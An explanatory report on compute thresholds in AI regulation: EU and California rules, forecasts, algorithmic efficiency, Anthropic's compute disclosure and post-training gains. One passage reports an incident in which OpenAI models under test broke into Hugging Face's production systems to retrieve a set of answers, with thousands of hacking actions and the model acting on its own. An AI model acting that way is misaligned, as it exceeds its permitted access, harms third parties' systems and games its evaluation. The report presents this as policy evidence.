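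The Commission made the test relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute, so a fixed limit would allow less retraining of large models than of small ones. Under SB 1047's fixed limit, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, while anything less would have produced a "derivative", according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. SB 53 instead uses the amount of compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that lightly fine-tunes another's model does not become a frontier developer.

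The European Commission acknowledges that few companies are likely to meet the EU's test soon. Even DeepSeek-R1's unusually heavy post-training was only about a quarter as large as the training before it. A company that met the test by modifying a model with systemic risk would take on the full set of duties, including notification. For other models, its duties to document the training and summarise the data would cover only the modification.

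The one-third rule assumes that a small amount of training cannot change a model's risks much, but Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A company could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous while staying well below the one-third threshold.

### The argument for using compute as a filter

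Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Regulators want a measure that follows risk closely and is easy to apply, so that companies know whether the law covers them, but it is hard to get both. Compute is easy to measure, but it is linked to risk only through loss and capabilities, and each of these links is imperfect.

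Heim and Koessler propose matching the burden to the quality of the measure. They would use compute as an initial filter to decide which models a regulator hears about and which ones the developer must examine closely. The results of that examination should decide what safeguards the model needs. They would allow a few precautions on the basis of compute alone, provided that developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They point out that other laws already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create.

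Heim and Koessler argue against using tested capability as the initial filter because nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer has to plan its compute in advance. Compute is also harder to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful, but using less compute generally makes the model worse. That holds only while training methods stay the same. Better methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute, and some frontier models have been trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

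Compute thresholds are meant to spare small companies and universities, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10²⁵ FLOP run and $70 million for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. They assume a price of $1.80 an hour for an H100, which they acknowledge is optimistic, and their total also implies very high utilisation. At the 40% utilisation Meta achieved, a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about $13 million at the same hourly price. The computing power that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller developers.

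Unlike the EU, Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and downstream companies fine-tune the same model so many times that constant recounting would be a heavy burden. The second reason is weaker now. They found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute and, apart from one small robotics model, never more than about 14%, but DeepSeek-R1's share was higher.

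*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats compute as a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and says that any law using a threshold needs a way to update it. The article suggests that compute could matter even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence case, a court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen harm. Government agencies could use compute in the same way when assessing threats to national security.

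Existing laws mostly use training compute as a filter. In the EU, a provider whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP must evaluate the model and assess its risks, and the measures it then has to take depend largely on what it finds. The cybersecurity and incident reporting requirements are exceptions, because they apply to every model with systemic risk.

### Checking the count from outside

Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without learning anything about the model's design or data. So far, this way of checking compute is mostly hypothetical. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to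 build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about compute.

Verification matters far more in the international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because the agreement would use compute to limit what anyone may build. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs. People could keep using existing models, but could not post-train them with more than 10²³ FLOP. These limits are well below the current frontier. The institute puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and estimates that a run at the 10²⁴ limit would cost around a million dollars.

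Low limits are harder to police because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips is much less noticeable than one of 10²⁶ on 100,000. The proposal calls for monitoring clusters as small as the equivalent of 16 H100s, though the institute admits that this is probably too small to monitor reliably. It calculates that 16 chips running constantly at their full 16-bit speed would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, long enough that someone might notice. At 40% utilisation, they would need five years. Large secret clusters would be a more serious problem.

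The agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, and inspectors would allow only methods that existed before the agreement took effect. Without that restriction, training runs below the limit could become more dangerous every year. Even so, the institute calls 10²⁴ a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

The disagreement with Heim and Koessler is largely about timing. If developers can test a finished model and still add safeguards in time, compute is needed only to identify which models to test. The institute fears that waiting until a model is finished would be too late, so it wants the limit to apply to training itself.

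### How many models will cross the lines?

A filter is useful only if it leaves regulators with a manageable number of models. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶, using Epoch AI's data. Both they and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast rapid growth:

| Forecast | Line (FLOP) | By | Low | Median | High |
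|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The low and high figures are not quite comparable, because Kumar and Manning give a 90% confidence interval, while Epoch AI gives the results of a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

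Kumar and Manning started with the total compute that the world will devote to AI, which they assumed grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of estimates of 3.4 and 6.3. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023. One of the most uncertain inputs is the share that goes to the largest model, which has mostly been between 10% and 50%.

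Epoch AI instead projected the size of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing power and the length of training, then estimated how many other models would come close to that size. In the median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year and needs a $200 billion cluster by 2030. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion.

The two forecasts agree reasonably well. If Epoch AI's median count grows at a steady rate between its two dates, it reaches about 120 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. But the forecasts aren't independent, because both depend on Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database misses many smaller models, so the forecasts are more likely to be too low than too high, especially for the 10²⁵ threshold as it falls further behind the frontier.

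The number of models that a law covers could be lower than these counts, because some developers will never offer their models in the EU or the United States. It could also be higher, because Epoch AI counts training runs rather than products. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, as one model, but a regulator might count them separately.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. That would give a regulator a steady workload, but whether a model was covered would depend on what other companies had trained. Models would also drop out of scope as larger ones were trained, even though they had not become safer.

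The forecasts are hard to check against events because most leading developers no longer publish their compute, but the direction seems right. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold in the following months.

### Will the EU move its line?

The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. Better algorithms make a model trained with a given amount of compute more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But cheaper hardware lets more and smaller companies reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that models just above it are fairly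 harmless.

So far most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. In July 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. An internal list of the Commission's 2026 priorities included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold appears to remain at 10²⁵ in December 2026.

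The gap between the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is growing. The Act defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission accepts that this level rises over time. A model slightly above the threshold may therefore be far from the frontier and still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Its provider can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark scores or forecasts from smaller models. The provider bears the burden of proof, safeguards it has added do not count in its favour, and all the duties apply until the Commission accepts its case.

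## How far do better algorithms loosen the link between compute and capability?

As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a given score took 10²⁴ FLOP last year and takes 2.5 × 10²³ this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely, but most are large enough to matter within a few years of a law's passage.

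Effective compute puts these gains on the same scale as ordinary compute:

Effective compute = C × gᵗ

Effective compute is C × gᵗ, where C is the training compute a developer used, g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since a chosen reference date. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 terms. It should perform about as well as a run 27 times larger using 2023 methods.

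### Where the gains come from

Some gains come from new architectures, most famously the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Others come from data. Cohere cites studies in which removing duplicate or unhelpful text improved a model without extra compute. Optimisers, the procedures that turn a model's errors into parameter updates, have also improved. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, race to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss, and a new optimiser called Muon brought some of the fastest early progress. Changes to the training recipe help too, such as Chinchilla's better balance between parameters and data.

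A gain in algorithmic efficiency reduces the number of operations, so it lowers the FLOP total that a regulator would see. Faster or cheaper hardware does not lower that total. Cohere notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a paper a year later described doing the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Most of that saving was in the price of each operation.

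### How fast is efficiency rising?

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

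To separate the effect of better methods from that of growing compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe. Within such a family, only compute changes. The paper gives each model a single capability score based on many benchmarks and fits a line:

Capability = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same. The intercept b stands for the quality of the recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models had enough data to estimate k, and the average was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly gain in efficiency is the factor by which a developer could cut compute and still break even:

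g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The answer depends heavily on which family supplies the slope:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect. When k is low, extra compute appears to do little, so the method attributes more of the progress to better algorithms. The paper treats the Llama 3.1 result as more suspect than the others but reports no strong reason to exclude it. Each family has only four models, all from the same company. Sixfold is therefore a reasonable central guess, but the evidence for it is very weak, and one of the intervals even includes the bottom of the range, which is no gain at all.

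The 2024 and 2025 estimates also measure somewhat different things, which probably explains part of the difference between threefold and sixfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tracked loss, while the later paper uses finished models' benchmark scores and so counts improvements in post-training, such as the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, as algorithmic progress.

Taken at face value, the newer estimate implies that better algorithms account for about half of recent progress. The capability score of the leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, and the paper estimates that better algorithms would have raised it by about 0.3 a year with compute held constant. That estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

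### Do small models gain as much as large ones?

Multiplying compute by a single yearly factor to account for better algorithms assumes that a new method helps equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes this assumption because data is lacking, but warns that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argue that the gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run. They tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold rise in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. Counting innovations they had not tested themselves brought the total to less than 100-fold. They found that most of the rest came from the switch to transformers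 from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's does, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. Including that effect, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold.

That total relies on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger runs. But if the effect is real, people training small models have gained far less from a decade of research than the headline rates imply, and an effective compute figure means little without both a scale and a date. A future method could instead help small runs most.

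### What three years do to a fixed threshold

Suppose a capability needed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute in 2023, which is the level of the US threshold. If efficiency triples each year, the same capability would need 10²⁶ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three years later. If efficiency quadruples each year, it would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are also below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model with that capability would no longer reach either threshold.

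| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) | Time until the need falls to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 4-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 9 months |

Training costs less when it takes fewer operations. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $130 million and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $5 million. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute required would fall below the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty.

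The example is hypothetical, since nobody is known to have trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. It also uses an average rate, and the compute needed for some capabilities falls much faster than for others. If the contrast that Zhang and colleagues found between mathematics and knowledge holds more widely, a capability that depends on knowing many facts may require a lot of compute for longer.

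A legislature could try to solve the problem by writing its threshold in effective compute, but the law would then need an official value for g, the rate at which algorithmic efficiency grows. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms would equal 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP of actual compute in 2026 if efficiency tripled each year, and 4.6 × 10²² if it rose sixfold each year, an eightfold difference after three years. Researchers don't know g nearly well enough for a legal duty to depend on it.

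### Hooker's small models

Sara Hooker, then the head of Cohere's research lab, argued more broadly in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and performance is too unstable to regulate by. Much of the evidence was that small models keep overtaking large ones. Cohere's policy primer summarising the essay gives several examples. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 27B outperform Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters also often matched or beat larger ones on a public leaderboard of open models.

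These comparisons are of parameter counts, and a small model can still use a lot of training compute if its developer trains it on enough text. BLOOM's developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, which comes to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters, but it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much compute.

BLOOM came out in July 2022 and Aya 23 in May 2024. Over those 22 months, efficiency gains of three- to sixfold a year compound to between 7- and 27-fold. So even if Aya 23 had used 22 times less compute than BLOOM, ordinary progress could explain most or all of the result.

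Falcon is harder to explain by algorithmic progress alone. It came out in September 2023 after training on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3 8B followed seven months later with about a fifth of that compute. Seven months of progress at the same rates accounts for a factor of two or three. The rest of the gap suggests that Falcon was inefficient for its time, which fits the wide spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found.

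Some of the other evidence in Cohere's primer is weaker. It cites research showing that engineers can delete many of a trained network's parameters without hurting performance, but they do so after training, so the research doesn't show that the compute was unnecessary. It also cites tasks on which larger models do worse, but overall capability has still risen with compute.

A good part of Hooker's case depends on comparing old models with new ones, or on counting parameters instead of FLOP. The comparison between old and new models still counts against a fixed threshold, because a law that stays in force for years applies the same threshold to both. Cohere suggests dynamic thresholds as one remedy. If the threshold moves with the frontier, only differences between models of the same date matter, and the evidence shows that compute is a noisy but useful guide to those differences.

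### Anthropic's disclosure

Until late 2026, this argument relied mostly on outsiders' estimates of how much compute the leading models used. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founders Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan disclosed some information from inside the company. Theirs are also the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law paper that did much to make compute the standard measure.

Algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, so total training compute now reflects a model's capability much less well than its pretraining loss does, Kaplan writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心. The article published Anthropic's pretraining loss figures in response to a similar release by OpenAI. Kaplan adds that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on the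 pace of its internal research. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less, 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models.

Kaplan's claim is in some tension with the finding by Mertens and colleagues that scale accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. But their sample ended in March 2025 and included older models trained with a small fraction of the leading models' compute. Scale can explain most of the difference between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 even if better methods explain most of the progress since then.

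Pretraining loss also suggests that something changed in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) examined figures for 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. They found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Better methods, larger runs or both could produce this faster decline, and the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

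### What the figure includes

Anthropic has not published the training compute of any individual Claude model, so "most" could cover a wide range of cases. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figures include post-training. If they excluded it, a model with modest pretraining and a huge amount of reinforcement learning could have qualified.

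It is also unclear whether Anthropic counted private synthetic data and the training of earlier models, as the EU's rules would require. Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed estimates of the size of AI training runs, suspects in a reply to backslashN that both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep pretraining the same model across several releases. Nesov also thinks Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If those guesses are right, an accurate figure for one training run could still leave out much of the compute behind the finished product.

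Nesov also points out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP would then include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. One model above that threshold is enough to bring its developer under California's SB 53, although the law's duties for particular frontier models would still not apply to the developer's models below it.

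Even on this reading the disclosure was news to a careful outsider. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each, which lowers the total by a factor of four:

6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An error of that size is common in such estimates, but here it moves the models across a legal threshold. It also casts some doubt on the forecasts of how many models will cross 10²⁶, which assume that leading developers will keep making their training runs larger.

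### The case for a lower line

McCandlish drew a policy conclusion from the figures. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported SB 53 with its 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, but has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, so that belief is hard to test, and a reputation for efficiency is good for business. Still, the threshold it recommends would cover more of its own models.

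McCandlish cited an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as an example of what the higher threshold misses. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, explains in technical detail how an AI agent broke into the company's systems that month. According to a California State Assembly document, two OpenAI models, one released and one unreleased, entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems while trying to retrieve a set of answers. The document quotes a Politico report that the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the model involved, and that the model acted on its own.

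McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left this incident outside the rules. Outsiders can't check that without knowing the training compute of the two OpenAI models. Even with a lower threshold, the incident would still have had to meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The incident is good evidence that models can cause serious trouble during testing, but weaker evidence about where to set the compute threshold.

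If algorithmic efficiency rises three- to sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, would make up for 15 to 25 months of progress, after which legislators would face the same problem again. The added burden on small companies might be modest, at least in California, where the duty to publish a safety framework also depends on revenue.

McCandlish also wants rules to take account of what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. California is considering steps in that direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (November 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development, and a power to cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

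### Why large runs still matter

According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. Researchers find better algorithms largely by training trial models, so a company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas. The compute total for a released model leaves out most of this work. A developer's whole stock of chips may therefore be a better guide to how fast it will improve than the size of its largest training run.

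Better algorithms also make the largest runs stronger. Suppose a new method triples everyone's effective compute. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP can now match what used to take 3 × 10²⁵, but a competitor with 10²⁶ FLOP and the same method is still ten times ahead. The slope in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the capability score. The frontier rises by 0.55 a year, so the larger developer would be roughly eight months ahead.

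That calculation assumes both developers know the same methods. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, and a secret method worth a tenfold gain would cancel the lead if the developer with less compute had it. If a method works better at large scale, as transformers seem to, the lead grows instead.

Anthropic's plans suggest that it still expects large gains from scale. 机器之心 reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining the company's next frontier model, to concentrate on security and alignment research. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the 3 × 10²⁶ that Nesov assumes for Fable 5.0. The delay is a meaningful precaution only if the run is likely to produce a more capable model.

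The disclosure matters most for proposals to control AI through international monitoring of chips. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers share algorithms openly, on the theory that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. The commenter backslashN called the disclosure bad news for such agreements. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, argued that if frontier models take less compute than the plan's designers thought, secret projects are easier and a pause can't last as long.

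Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and the methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, a developer would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. On 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, that would take about eight years. But if efficiency keeps rising three- to sixfold a year, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP within 15 to 25 months, and the same chips could complete the training in under ten months.

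## What does pretraining compute miss once pretraining ends?

A model's pretraining compute is fixed once pretraining ends, but its developer and users can keep improving the model. Epoch AI described the problem this creates for regulators in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining used 90–99% of training compute, so counting only pretraining missed little. Epoch AI argues that developers have since found kinds of training that improve a model far more per operation. Developers also spend compute on other models that help train the final one, and a finished model can do more when it has tools and time to reason.

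### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. Reinforcement learning then trains it on its own attempts at problems, and works best when a program can check the answers, as with arithmetic or code. The model writes several attempts at each problem, reasoning step by step before giving an answer. The program scores each attempt, often 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In a common version, the developer then updates the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

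In reinforcement learning, writing an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, and the update takes the usual 6N. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts another 2N if the developer also runs a reference copy of the model to help keep the trained one from drifting too far. A token of reinforcement learning can therefore take 10N operations, compared with 6N in pretraining.

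OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, made this kind of training famous. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, the score rose from 50% to 95%. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, spending 10% more compute on pretraining would have lowered the loss by only about half a percent.

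DeepSeek's models are a firmer example because the company has published more about their training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and cost about $1 million.

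Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already proposed a way to express such gains in terms of training compute. They add the improvement to a model trained with C operations and measure its score, then estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to get the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

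Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applies this method to o1. It fits an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and GPQA Diamond scores of OpenAI's GPT models. On that curve, matching o1's score would take about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Estimates for other benchmarks and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central guess of 10. These estimates rely on few data points and on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. The gain from reasoning was large for competition mathematics but very small for writing fiction or guessing where someone took a photograph.

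Reasoning training started small and grew quickly. OpenAI said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. Epoch AI interprets this figure as covering only reasoning training, and estimated from it that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. A single jump is weak evidence for a trend. The pace also could not have lasted long, because if reasoning training takes 10% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal.

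Some developers seem to use at least as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as showing about equal amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning. In 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a coding model whose post-training took more compute than the pretraining of its base model. Cursor, which makes coding software, had scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold from the previous version without changing the base model. It didn't name that model, and if the model was small, its pretraining compute would have been easy to exceed. These cases show that an even split is possible, but two are too few to show what is typical of leading models.

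Experiments can also suggest how to split compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. According to the formula they fitted, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The largest budget they considered was 10²¹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, so the upward trend is more informative than the percentages.

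Because a chess move is either right or wrong, Shen and colleagues could also see what reinforcement learning had changed. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted a correct move that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The share of puzzles solved on the first try kept rising, while for the larger models the share solved at least once in 16 tries hardly changed. Much of the gain was therefore in reliability, which matters a lot in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 12% of the time, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so 82% of the time.

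### Longer reasoning at inference

Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of more time. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it answers. Each new token can draw on the earlier ones, so the model can try an approach, find an error and start again. This changes neither its parameters nor its training compute.

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, used charts that OpenAI released with o1 to compare scaling inference compute with scaling reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

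Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, that the charts have few data points, and that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one published comparison, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer reinforcement learning method as with an older one. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore uncertain. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already do, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs.

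It is uncertain how much of a reasoning model's improvement comes from longer thinking. Ord found that most of the improvement in an early reasoning model came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and attributed about half of the compute-equivalent gain to training and half to longer thinking. By either estimate, a large part of a reasoning model's ability appears only when someone pays for the extra tokens.

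Inference bills can rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that a longer task takes a model more tokens for the same reason that it takes a person more hours. Higher bills would mean that progress comes from spending more on inference only if they rose relative to the cost of having people do the same tasks.

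*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…* (2026), an analysis on LessWrong, looked for a rise in inference costs relative to human costs in METR's time-horizon data. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. On tasks near each model's horizon, successful runs by frontier models cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. Successful runs tend to be cheaper, but including failures did not reveal a rising trend either. The models themselves seem to have improved, and a bigger inference budget can further increase what they can do.

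### Tools and surrounding software

A model that can run code or search the web can do jobs that it cannot do from memory. The software around the model carries out its requests and returns the results as text so that it can continue, but this software adds nothing to the model's training compute. Epoch AI gives the examples of o3, which scored much higher with tools than without, and Claude Code, a program that gives Anthropic's models the tools they need for software work. In Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, better software nearly doubled the share of bugs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed.

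Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements of this kind in 2023, when GPT-3 and similar models supplied most of the evidence:

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | Same |
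| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Same |

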